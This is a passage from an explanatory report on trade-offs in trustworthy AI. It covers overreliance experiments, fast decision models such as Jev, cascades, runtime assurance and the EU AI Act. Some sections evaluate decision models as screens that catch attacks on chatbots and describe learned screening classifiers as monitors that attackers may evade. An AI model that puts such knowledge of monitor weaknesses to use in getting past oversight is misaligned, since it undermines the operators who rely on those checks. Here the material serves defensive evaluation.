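| After a first decision | No | 0.79 | 79 s | 36% |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 s | – |
| Before deciding | Yes | 0.74 | 41 s | 59% |
| After a first decision | Yes | 0.76 | 55 s | 44% |

Without timers, the two ways of giving advice worked about equally well. With timers, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster and followed far more bad advice, but their score was not significantly lower. At these speeds, somebody with advice from the start could treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, compared with 22 for somebody who had to decide first. Relying on the system was a reasonable way to save time here because bad advice lost people at most one point, but it would not be if one mistake in a hundred killed a patient.

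People who relied heavily on the system in the first half usually did so in the second. When they were under time pressure, having to decide before seeing the advice raised their average score on hard puzzles from 0.55 to 0.70, while people who relied on the system less gained nothing from the delay. Swaroop and colleagues suggest adapting the timing of advice to the person and the difficulty of the case. They found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, and the participants were not emergency room doctors, so it needs testing before anyone builds a medical system on it.

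### Explanations that are cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. In five studies with 731 participants, they varied the difficulty of a maze and of the explanation that came with a simulated system's advice. People relied less on wrong advice when the explanation made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze themselves. Larger rewards for being right also reduced overreliance.

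People behave sensibly when they check advice only if checking is quick. Suppose advice is wrong 20% of the time and avoiding an error is worth 100 seconds of effort. Checking is then worth 20 seconds of effort on average, so people will check an explanation that takes 10 seconds to verify, but they won't spend a minute solving the problem again.

This may explain the disappointing results with reviews. To check whether the highlighted words represent a review fairly, people have to read the rest of it, and by then they have done the whole task. But an explanation that is easy to check can still mislead if it supports too weak a claim. In the alien experiment, people could use the stated reason to confirm that a medicine was suitable, but not that it was the best one. An explanation of a recommended treatment would need to cover the main alternatives, which takes longer to read.

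### Prediction sets as decision aids

A prediction set lists possible answers without giving reasons for any of them. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial of such sets on three tasks. Some people worked alone, some saw a list with a fixed number of likely answers, and others saw a conformal prediction set, whose length varies with the model's uncertainty. People with conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people with fixed lists in all three tasks, but they were not always faster than people who worked alone.

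Cresswell adds that people do better with smaller sets. Protecting sets against attack makes them larger, so it probably makes them less helpful. A set of 59 possible labels for a photograph may have a valid guarantee but be little help to someone who has to decide quickly.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that it is also unclear how a person should best use a prediction set. If the vehicle brakes when the chance of an obstacle reaches 2%, a calibrated probability of 5% means it should brake. But if a set built with a 90% guarantee contains only "clear", the chance could still be above or below 2%. Sets are therefore more useful to somebody who can narrow them down with further knowledge than to somebody who must act on the set alone.

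### Seconds or afterwards

An attribution that takes 2.4 milliseconds meets the obstacle detector's deadline, but only another program could use it in time. A person with several seconds can use a calibrated confidence score, a short prediction set or one step that is quick to verify. The evidence is better for confidence scores and prediction sets than for highlighted words or bar charts, which are just as quick to display but often don't help people spot errors.

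Sampled Shapley values and long chains of thought are mainly useful for later review, when their delay matters much less. As the Berkeley agenda proposed, engineers can save each input and replay the decision afterwards. They also need to keep the exact version of the model, or the attribution will describe a different model. An operator has to save a chain of thought when the model writes it, because a second run may produce different reasoning.

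Engineers also have limited time to review explanations. At ten decisions a second, the detector makes 300 in the 30 seconds an engineer spends on one explanation. Engineers can review low-confidence decisions first, but they should also review a random sample of the rest, since an attack or a change in conditions can produce high-confidence mistakes.

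## Fast decision models and text-generating models compared on all four properties

In September 2026 TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that decides quickly and gives no written reasons. Its output goes to other programs, not people. For example, a shop's software might send it a customer's message and ask whether the customer wants a refund. Jev returns a probability, and the shop's code decides what to do with it.

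A request contains a description of the situation, called the state, and one or more questions of three types:

- Choice lists up to 255 options, and Jev returns a probability for each.
- Score describes between 2 and 10 levels of a scale, and Jev returns a probability for each level and their weighted average.
- Noul asks a yes/no question, and Jev returns the probability of "yes".

Rivals followed within weeks. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, describes Microsoft's.

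An ordinary language model can answer in the same way. An engineer labels the options A, B and C, runs the model once, reads the probability of each label as the next token, and rescales the three probabilities to total 100%. If A has 60%, B has 20% and C has 0%, rescaling gives A 75% and B 25%. Decision models usually start as language models and get further training on such questions. TypeSafe keeps Jev's design secret, but *Bongard* (2026) cites an outsider who inferred from the service's behaviour that Jev is built like most language models.

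### What TypeSafe claims and concedes

TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), claims in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds, compared with 3 to 329 seconds for leading language models. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and output is free, though Almeida concedes he can't prove that the price is unsubsidised. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* reports the company's headline claim that Jev is 193 times faster and 445 times cheaper.

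He also claims that Jev's probabilities are calibrated and that it can't hallucinate. The second claim is true only in the sense that Jev can't return an option that isn't on the list. It can still choose the wrong option, and its probabilities add up to one even when no option is right. *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) points out that probabilities can add up to one without being calibrated.

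TypeSafe also publishes a list of Jev 1.13's weaknesses. According to techtrenches.dev's *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence*, TypeSafe says that the model is weak at arithmetic, doesn't count reliably, loses accuracy on questions that take several linked steps, and gets worse as irrelevant material accumulates in the state.

### Two independent tests

Delaunay's audit, a preprint by a single author from November 2026, tested five models of this kind that anybody can download, but not Jev itself. Together AI's Tev1 has versions with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, Bespoke Labs' Nimble has 9 billion, and Cloudflare's Clef has versions with 9 and 27 billion. The comparison model was Gemma4-8B, a Google language model with 8 billion parameters. It answered with a single token, with probabilities written out as text, or after a chain of thought. Besides the 86 planted rules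 described earlier, the audit used four datasets:

- 300 ordinary pairs of sentences, where the model must judge whether the first implies the second.
- 300 misleading pairs, which share words without sharing meaning. "The nurse beside the driver slept", for instance, contains "the driver slept" but doesn't imply it.
- 300 emergency-room notes, which a program assembled from templates, with three levels of urgency.
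- 250 short messages to a chatbot, half of them attacks.

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev 1.13 on 37 public datasets with 346,009 requests, which cost $9.15. It also put the same questions to two ordinary language models using the single-token method.

### Speed

The table gives Delaunay's median time for a multiple-option question, along with accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on the misleading pairs. The last column shows the ECE after temperature scaling.

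| Model | Time | Correct | ECE | ECE, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 26 ms | 66.3% | 21.3% | 4.2% |
| Tev1-4B | 45 ms | 93.3% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 64 ms | 92.3% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| Nimble-9B | 250 ms | 89.3% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Clef-27B | 1,953 ms | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Gemma4-8B, one token | 74 ms | 81.0% | 14.4% | 4.8% |
| Gemma4-8B, written probabilities | 770–1,133 ms | 54.0% | 37.8% | 16.8% |
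| Gemma4-8B, chain of thought | 4,856 ms | – | – | – |

Gemma took 74 milliseconds to answer with one token and 66 times as long with a chain of thought. The three fastest decision models took between a third and nine tenths of Gemma's one-token time. Nearly all of the speedup therefore comes from not writing text, and an engineer can get it from any language model whose token probabilities are accessible.

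Delaunay ran everything on one consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Even at four bits per parameter, Clef-27B takes up at least 13.5 gigabytes, so its two-second time may be due more to the card than to the model.

Jev took an average of 0.36 seconds per request in the test by Deußer and colleagues, including network time. That is within the range TypeSafe claims, but a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second would travel about 7 metres in that time.

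### Calibration

The smallest model was right on 66% of the misleading pairs, with an average confidence of 88%. Its ECE on ordinary pairs was 3.7%, so a test on those alone would have missed its overconfidence. The larger decision models did much better on misleading pairs, although the smaller Tev1-4B beat both 9-billion-parameter models.

All four larger decision models were better calibrated on these pairs than Gemma. Temperature scaling cut single-token Gemma's calibration error from 14.4% to 4.8%, which removed most of the difference in calibration but not the difference in accuracy.

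On the emergency-room notes the ranking was reversed. Single-token Gemma was right 99.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.3%. The four larger decision models were right at least 97% of the time, but their confidence was too low, which gave them ECEs of 9% to 11%. Clef-27B, tested on half of the notes, got every one right with an average confidence of 91%. A hospital that let the model decide only when its confidence was above 95% would have sent doctors many notes that the model had classified correctly. The notes come from templates and are much easier to classify than the ones doctors write.

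The audit doesn't show that slower answers are generally better or worse calibrated. Gemma's written probabilities took at least ten times as long as its single token and were worse calibrated on misleading pairs, but better on ordinary ones (4.5% against 28.6%). The audit also can't show what reasoning would have added, because Delaunay timed the chain of thought but never scored its answers.

The choice of Gemma weakens the comparison further. Delaunay ran it with its parameters rounded to about four bits each, while the smaller decision models kept eight. All five decision models were also built from another language model, Qwen3.5, so some of their advantage may come from Qwen3.5 rather than the extra training. Comparing them with an unmodified Qwen3.5 would have been fairer.

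Deußer and colleagues came closer to that comparison by testing Jev against Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. Average ECE over 33 datasets was 7.4% for Jev and 7.5% for Qwen. Jev scored higher on 27 of the 37 datasets, and on 11 of them the lead was too large to attribute to chance. TypeSafe's claim of calibrated probabilities holds up fairly well, but an ordinary model was calibrated about as well without special training for it.

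Jev did much worse on some datasets than its averages suggest. It was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets of multiple-option questions, most of all where it was least accurate. On messages labelled by emotion, it was right 58.5% of the time, with an ECE of 27.9%, although some of those labels are doubtful. Accuracy also depended heavily on language. On one reading test, Jev answered 97.2% of the questions correctly in English and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde.

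Some of the good results may also overstate Jev's ability. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in English, Jev scored higher on subjects full of calculation (94.3%) than on the others (91.3%), although TypeSafe lists arithmetic as a weakness. Both ordinary models scored lower on the calculation subjects than on the others. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev's training data included MMLU questions, but they can't check this.

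### The number called "confidence"

Decision models return a separate number labelled "confidence" with each multiple-option answer. Delaunay worked out what it is. In four of the five models it measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

confidence = 1 − *H* / ln *K*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

*K* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of their probabilities. For an answer with probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the three terms of the entropy are 0.098, 0.171 and 0.135, which add up to 0.404. Dividing by ln 3, or 1.099, gives 0.368, and subtracting that from 1 gives the model's reported confidence, 0.632. If the probabilities are calibrated, the most probable option has a 0.896 chance of being right.

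Clef-27B uses another formula, and so does Jev according to its documentation:

confidence = (*K* · *p*ₘₐₓ − 1) / (*K* − 1)

Here *p*ₘₐₓ is the highest probability. The same answer gets a confidence score of 0.844. A program that acts only when confidence exceeds 0.8 would accept this answer from one model and reject it from another, even though the probabilities are identical.

The entropy version is also a worse guide to errors. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one on misleading sentence pairs, Tev1-0.8B's top probability was higher for the right answer 68% of the time, but its entropy-based confidence number was higher only 59% of the time. The scoring may explain part of this gap. The model chose among "implied", "contradicted" and "neither", but Delaunay merged the last two. A model that gives those two 49% each puts a 98% probability on the second sentence not being implied,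 yet its confidence number is 0.29.

### Typing errors and bundled questions

Delaunay added typing errors to 20% of the longer words in the ordinary pairs. This changed 17% of Tev1-0.8B's answers and lowered its accuracy by 10 points. It changed 8.3% of answers for Tev1-4B and Clef-Flash-9B, and 5.0% for Nimble-9B. The errors were random, and an attacker could choose more damaging ones.

Tev1-0.8B had a less obvious weakness with requests that contained two questions. On 900 inputs, adding a multiple-option question changed 11.7% of its yes/no answers, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 92.0% to 82.7%. Delaunay also reports 22.4% for a subset of 450 inputs. These percentages imply 105 changed answers in the whole set and 101 in the subset, which would leave only four in the other half, so the two runs probably differed in some other way.

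The likely cause is that these models read a request from beginning to end, so later parts can draw on earlier ones. When the yes/no question came first, only 0.9% of the model's answers changed. Adding an irrelevant companion question ("Is the text written in English?") also changed only 0.9%, so the longer request was not the problem. Tev1-4B changed only 0.2% of its yes/no answers, but Clef-27B changed 16.9%. Delaunay advises asking important questions separately, or at least first.

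Jev may not have this problem, because its documentation, quoted in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), describes the model as evaluating questions "in parallel and in isolation against the same state". But isolation also prevents Jev from using the relationships between questions. Deußer and colleagues asked it 28 separate questions about which emotions a comment expressed. Since it answered each one alone, it couldn't take into account that a comment usually expresses only one or two. Over all requests of this kind, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 20.9%, when the right figure was 4.1%. Setting a separate threshold for each question, using 1,000 labelled examples, corrected much of the resulting error.

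### Detecting attacks

Decision models are fast enough to screen every message before it reaches a language model. Among Delaunay's models, at a threshold of 50%, Tev1-0.8B caught 9.6% of the 125 attacks, Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B each caught about 70%, Clef-Flash-9B caught 80.0% and Clef-27B caught 95.2%. Single-token Gemma caught 63.2%.

The low figures are partly due to the threshold. Given one attack and one harmless message, even Tev1-0.8B assigned the attack the higher probability 93% of the time. Jev behaved similarly on another set of 116 messages, catching half of the attacks and raising no false alarms. As with the vehicle's brakes, a 50% threshold is rarely right when a miss is worse than a false alarm.

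Only Tev1-0.8B raised any false alarms on the 125 harmless messages, 50 of which contained words such as "password" or "ignore". The other models' results are encouraging but compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.9%. Delaunay would have needed about 6,000 harmless messages without a false alarm to show a rate as low as the 0.05% of Anthropic's newer screening system. The attacks came from a fixed collection, so the catch rates are weak evidence of how well the models would catch attackers who adapt, like those in Nasr and colleagues' study.

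### Explaining a model that gives no reasons

To explain a decision model's answer, an engineer has to compute an attribution. Delaunay reports that estimating Shapley values from up to 512 runs takes 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the fast models, about 50 times as long as the decision itself. The same estimate takes about 15 seconds with single-token Gemma, and between 4 and 41 minutes if Gemma writes text on every run.

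The shortest times are hard to reconcile with the rest of the audit. The fastest model handled at most 40 requests a second. Even if reusing repeated results saves 45% of the runs, the remaining 282 would take 7 seconds at that rate, unless the model processes texts with missing words much faster than complete ones.

The extra runs that Shapley values require made them better at finding the planted rules. When any one of three code words was enough to make a note an emergency, Shapley values ranked all three words at the top in all 28 tests. Leave-one-out found 64% of the words, and LIME found 57%.

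Shapley values still can't tell "either word is enough" from "both words are needed", as the two obstacle detectors showed earlier. For that, Delaunay measured how pairs of words interact. In the simplest case, with *v* for the model's output, the interaction is

*v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither)

If either word is enough, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If both are needed, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. With probabilities, the method identified the two-word "either" rule in 23 of 28 tests. It succeeded in all 28 when Delaunay replaced each probability *p* with its log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which spread out values close to 1. For example, a fall from 98.9% to 94.3% becomes a fall from 4.5 to 2.8 in log-odds. For rules that needed both words, plain probabilities worked slightly better. These tests include only cases in which the model obeyed the rule, and Tev1-0.8B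 obeyed the rule in just 34% of all cases.

The methods did less well on the emergency-room notes. About 48% of the words that Shapley values ranked highest for Tev1-0.8B came from the sentences that determined the urgency, compared with 55% for leave-one-out and 33% for a random ranking. Gemma can name the words behind its own answer in about a second, and 52.5% of the words it named came from those sentences. Written reasons were therefore about as plausible as computed ones and took no longer to get. None of these percentages shows that a model relied on the words.

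Replaying a decision later works only if the model hasn't changed. Delaunay's downloaded models gave identical outputs every time. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reran Jev on 2,783 cases after five days, and 3.7% of its decisions had changed.

### Decisions that depend on earlier ones

Deußer and colleagues also had Jev play text games, choosing each action from a list. In blackjack, where all the relevant information is visible, it made the best choice 90% of the time. It was right in 99.9% of the 3,167 decisions in which its confidence was at least 90%.

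Jev did much worse when it had to keep track of what had already happened. In a set of 134 household tasks, such as putting a clean mug in the coffee machine, Jev completed 35%, Qwen 54% and a hand-written program 90%. Almost half of Jev's steps repeated one of the previous two steps and got the same result, even though each request listed every earlier step and its outcome.

In another game the player crosses slippery ice and may slide sideways into a hole. Jev moved towards the goal in all but 2 of 4,354 decisions, even though the best move was often away from it. Its average confidence was 70% for good moves and 69% for bad ones, so no confidence threshold could have separated them. The failure largely disappeared when each option's description included where the move could lead. Ordinary code can often compute these consequences in advance, so the model only has to choose among them.

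Qwen also failed on the ice, so the problem isn't unique to Jev. But Deußer and colleagues had switched off Qwen's reasoning, which they expect would have raised its accuracy at a higher cost. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* gives an idea of that cost. In its own test of decisions by software agents, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 scored 0.884 at about 73 times Jev's cost per case, while the best of the cheap decision models, Eikos-27B, scored 0.795 at 1.4 times Jev's cost.

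## Combining the properties in one system

Engineers can combine a cheap decision model with an expensive reasoning model in a cascade, where the cheap model takes every case first and passes some on to the expensive one. The Berkeley agenda's chain of models is an example. In the test of software agents described above, GPT-6.1 cost about 73 times as much per case as Jev. If Jev took every case first and passed a fifth of them on to GPT-6.1, the average cost would be 1 + 0.2 × 73, or about 15.6 times that of Jev alone.

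### Cascades

Here is an invented example. A fast model takes 50 milliseconds per case and keeps only the cases in which its confidence is high, of which it gets 1% wrong. A slow model takes a further 5 seconds on each case it receives and gets 3% wrong, because it receives the hard ones. If the fast model passes on a share *q* of all cases,

average time = 0.05 + 5*q* seconds

error rate = 1% · (1 − *q*) + 3% · *q*

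| Conditions | Passed on | Average time | Median time | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20% | 1.05 s | 0.05 s | 1.4% |
| Shift or attack | 60% | 3.05 s | 5.05 s | 2.2% |

Under normal conditions the cascade works well, with an overall error rate of 1.4%. If the fast model had to answer the hard fifth of cases itself and got 20% of them wrong, the overall rate would be 4.8%.

In the second row, bad weather or an attacker has lowered the fast model's confidence. The error rate rises by less than one percentage point, but the average time almost triples and the median rises a hundredfold, because the cascade passes uncertain cases to a slower stage. That delay is worth accepting for a loan application but is dangerous in a vehicle that travels 100 metres in five seconds.

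The average of 3.05 seconds also holds only if the slow model has enough hardware. Suppose ten cases arrive every second and the hardware can run 15 slow cases at once, finishing three a second. Normally, two of the ten need the slow model. When that share rises to 60%, six need it, so the queue grows by three cases every second. After a minute, 180 cases are waiting, and a new one waits another minute before the slow model starts on it. As with early exits, an attacker can cause this delay without producing any wrong answers.

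Yet the second row is the favourable case, because the fast model's confidence fell when its inputs became harder. Suppose instead that its confidence stays high while its error rate on the cases it keeps rises from 1% to 5%. It still passes 20% of cases to the slow model, and the average time is still 1.05 seconds, but the overall error rate is now 4.6%. An operator can monitor the share passed on without knowing the right answers, and so would notice the extra delay in the second row but not the extra errors here. One remedy is to send a random sample of the confident cases to the slow model afterwards, when nobody is waiting, and count the disagreements.

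The fast model's confidence threshold sets a point on its risk–coverage curve, but the best threshold also depends on how much better the slow model would do. If an error is as bad as 100 seconds of delay, a 5-second delay is worthwhile only when it lowers the chance of an error by at least 5 percentage points. If the fast model would get a case wrong 30% of the time and the slow model 28% of the time, the case needs new evidence or a person rather than either model.

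In *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems*, Kshirsagar recommends passing a case to a person whenever uncertainty exceeds a threshold set for the field. Kshirsagar notes that human review adds delay without improving accuracy when the task is simple and the system is confident, and claims that people consistently do better than the system on the most uncertain cases. But people had no such advantage in the income-prediction experiment by Zhang and colleagues, so engineers should measure how well people do on the cases the system would pass on before making a person the last stage of a cascade.

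### Runtime assurance

A vehicle can't wait five seconds for a better answer, but it can brake. Runtime assurance builds on this by having a simple controller take over when danger is near. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It has three parts:

1. An advanced controller normally runs the system. It may be a neural network that nobody can verify.
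2. A baseline controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify.
3. A monitor checks the state of the system at regular intervals and hands control to the baseline controller when necessary.

The monitor must hand over while the baseline controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose the baseline controller brakes with a deceleration *b* from speed *v*. The monitor checks every *T* seconds, and at most *D* seconds pass between a check and full braking. The monitor has to hand over as soon as the distance to the obstacle falls below

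*v* · (*T* + *D*) + *v*² / (2*b*)

The sum includes *T* because an obstacle just beyond this distance at one check will not trigger a handover until the next. At 20 metres per second, with braking at 7 metres per second squared, *T* = 0.1 seconds and *D* = 0.2 seconds, the distance is about 35 metres (6 + 28.6). Since nobody has verified the advanced controller, engineers also have to allow for the worst it could do before the handover. If it could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared for those 0.3 seconds, the distance rises to about 37 metres.

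Both times must be upper limits, so a monitor that usually takes 20 milliseconds but occasionally takes half a second must be treated as taking half a second. A one-second hold like the one in Uber's software would add 20 metres to the required distance.

The monitor must also measure the distance reliably. If it uses the same classifier as the advanced controller, a painted pattern that hides a trailer from the controller will also hide it from the monitor. A radar that detects any object in the vehicle's path, without labeling it, removes this shared weakness. Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which Uber had switched off before the Tempe crash, was an independent backup of roughly this kind.

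Runtime assurance eases several of these conflicts. The advanced controller can be fast and opaque because the safety argument depends on two simple parts, the monitor and the baseline controller, which engineers can read and formally verify. The advanced controller's decisions also don't each need a certified radius, since the baseline controller limits the damage when one is wrong.

One drawback is that the monitor sometimes takes over unnecessarily. A vehicle following another at 25 metres would brake constantly if its monitor treated the car in front as stationary. Engineers can reduce the required following distance by assuming that the car in front also needs room to stop, but that assumption fails if that car hits something. An attacker can also stop the vehicle by making its radar detect objects that aren't there, much as other attacks force a system to abstain.

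An aircraft can't simply stop, so its baseline controller has to keep it flying. F-16s in service carry a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It acts as late as it safely can so it doesn't interfere with deliberate low flying. Here the unverified controller is the pilot, but the same arrangement could supervise a learned controller.

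In 2022 and 2023, the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA used software trained by machine learning to fly the X-62A, a modified F-16. The tests included mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off, and DARPA reported in 2024 that they never needed to during the dogfights. This is encouraging for the learned controller, but it means the dogfights barely tested the backup. Using test pilots to monitor one aircraft also costs far more than using a program, and pilots react more slowly.

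Language models are harder to supervise in this way because no formula defines a harmful answer. The screening classifiers described earlier serve as the monitor, with refusal as the simple fallback, but these classifiers are themselves learned and open to attack. Runtime assurance works better when a language model takes actions that a program can check. For example, ordinary code can block every payment above a set limit, whatever reasons the model gives.

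### Floors, and tests after every change

Engineers still have to decide which combination of properties is good enough. One method is to set a floor for each property that must not fall below some level, and then improve the others as far as possible. The three invented detectors from the first section show how this works:

| Design | Correct on ordinary readings | Correct on attacked readings | Time per reading |
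|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 45% | 30 ms |
| B | 90% | 70% | 90 ms |
| C | 88% | 60% | 20 ms |

Suppose the detector must finish within 50 milliseconds and classify at least 85% of ordinary readings correctly. Designs A and C qualify, and C is more accurate under attack. If the minimum for ordinary readings rises to 90%, only A qualifies, and accuracy under attack drops from C's 60% to A's 45%. If engineers also require 50% accuracy under attack, no design qualifies, and they know before deployment that they need a new design, faster hardware or a lower minimum.

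A single weighted score can hide such a failure. If engineers add the two accuracy figures, B scores highest, with 160 points against 148 for C and 141 for A, although it misses the 50-millisecond deadline on every reading. But floors are partly arbitrary too. Here a five-point difference changed which design won, so engineers should check what they would gain from a slightly lower floor.

A floor is only useful if engineers can test it. To be 95% sure that a detector misses no more than 1% of cyclists, they need 299 readings of cyclists with no misses. If one reading in twenty contains a cyclist, that takes about 6,000 readings. Ten readings of the same cyclist within a second are nearly identical, so each of the 299 should show a different cyclist.

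Cresswell gives engineers a procedure for handling the properties together. Before development, they list the properties that matter and rank them, with help from the system's users and the people it affects. They decide which properties they cannot compromise on, choose a measure for each and automate the tests where they can. They also look up known conflicts between properties and estimate how likely and how serious each would be. After every change they test all the properties, and they settle any conflict according to the ranking. Agreeing on the ranking beforehand matters because, once the results are in, it is tempting to treat whichever property has just improved as the most important.

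Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) warn in *Implementing Responsible AI* that, without such a ranking, developers may settle conflicts haphazardly by letting one principle dominate. They add that retraining on new data without thorough tests can make a system unstable or change its behaviour in unintended ways. Routine retraining therefore counts as a change to the system, even if the code is unchanged. A detector retrained on winter footage may need a new temperature to calibrate its confidence and a new threshold for its prediction sets.

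If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of failing through bad luck, a good system will fail at least one 64% of the time. Engineers can repeat a failed test on fresh data, but they also need some data that they never use to choose between versions, or they will gradually select whichever version happens to suit the tests. Changes to the system can also interact. Removing each of five changes in turn takes only five runs of the tests, but finding every harmful combination could take 32.

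### Whether the properties must be handled together

Cresswell's procedure follows from his broader argument that engineers can't make a system trustworthy by adding a separate solution for each property, because later solutions undermine earlier ones. He found such harm in both directions for every pair of properties in his survey, even though he mostly considered one technique per property, and he infers that it is common. The survey doesn't show how large the conflicts are. Sanderson and colleagues also include interactions that help both properties, or that help or harm depending on circumstances, so joint testing may uncover gains as well as losses.

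One of the three objections Cresswell considers is that accuracy matters most, and that several safeguards together could reduce it too far. He replies that even the most accurate model has no practical use until it is deployed, and that deployment requires complying with laws on matters such as fairness and privacy. This reply depends on what the laws require. If a law sets no minimum level of robustness, a developer may be able to comply with a model that has very little.

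Another objection is that some trade-offs are fundamental, so trying to improve both properties at once is pointless. Cresswell answers that practitioners should then set priorities. A hard limit does make priorities more necessary, since no later invention will remove the need to choose.

The last objection is that handling so many properties together is unrealistic. In response, Cresswell proposes concentrating on the most important properties and the most serious risks. But the work grows quickly, since five properties form 10 pairs and ten form 45, not counting conflicts that appear only when three techniques are combined. He concedes that nobody has a complete solution. He suggests that researchers adjust the settings of all the techniques at once to improve the Pareto frontier, and build benchmarks that measure many properties together. Kshirsagar still lists the lack of such a benchmark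 as an open problem.

### The EU AI Act

The main technical duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems with certain listed uses, such as judging whether a person can repay a loan, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the safety components.

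Most of this doesn't cover the obstacle detector, because cars come under separate vehicle legislation and the Act's technical articles don't apply to them directly. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to a similar arrangement. The European Commission now has to write the relevant AI requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2028.

Three articles of the Act deal with these properties in the systems it applies to. *Article 13*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers transparency. Article 14, which the law firms Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal reproduce in part, covers human oversight. *Article 15*, published by the European Commission, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

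| Property | What Articles 13 to 15 require |
|---|---|
| Explainability | An organisation using the system can interpret its output and use it appropriately |
| Robustness to faults | The system is "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies |
| Robustness to attacks | The system resists attempts to alter its outputs, including adversarial examples and poisoned training data |
| Reliable confidence | No explicit requirement |
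| Timeliness | No explicit requirement |

None of the three articles sets a numerical requirement. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and the provider (usually the developer) must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. It gives backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness, which would include runtime assurance. Article 13 requires an appropriate type and degree of transparency but doesn't specify an attribution method or a test of faithfulness.

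Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it in a safe state and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Awareness may not be enough, given how often people followed wrong advice in the experiments described earlier. The operator in Tempe also had only 0.2 seconds after the alert, which is too little time to use a stop button. Effective oversight therefore depends on timeliness, although the Act has no explicit rule on it.

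Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, providers must handle conflicts between requirements by considering how the requirements interact and finding an "appropriate balance" between them. They must also test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. This is close to the method of setting floors, except that the provider decides how high the floors are. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify who makes that judgment.

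In practice, the provider makes the first judgement. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor, so the developer of a loan model, for example, assesses its own product. A national authority can challenge the result later.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the provisions on both subjects. Article 15 awkwardly treats accidental faults under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity. Under the 2026 regulation, a system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on digital products in general, automatically counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but its provider would still have to show robustness to faults separately.

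A provider that put a model of a system on the market before the new dates can keep selling it without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Providers of other systems therefore have a reason to leave an old design alone, even when a redesign would make it more robust.

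### European standards and the NIST framework

Technical standards are supposed to define "appropriate" in terms that engineers can test. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The standards are late, and the EU cites this and delays in setting up national authorities among its reasons for the postponement.

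Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (July 2026) described the extra time as a chance for the standardisation committee to publish the standards. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from Denmark's standards body (ds.dk), reported that work on them was continuing. The 2026 regulation also requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and the EU's product laws together. It isn't clear whether any of these standards will contain minimum figures. A single robustness figure would make little sense for both a loan model and a medical scanner, so the standards may specify how to measure a property and leave the level to the provider.

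NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 also leaves organisations to decide how much risk is acceptable. Its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI include security, resilience and explainability but not timeliness. Like Cresswell, NIST holds that dealing with each characteristic separately is not enough. It asks organisations to settle trade-offs openly and to be able to justify the result.

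A company that sells the same loan model in Frankfurt and Chicago could choose its own thresholds under both the AI Act and the NIST framework. From December 2027, if the model is new or significantly changed, the Act will require the company to set them before testing.
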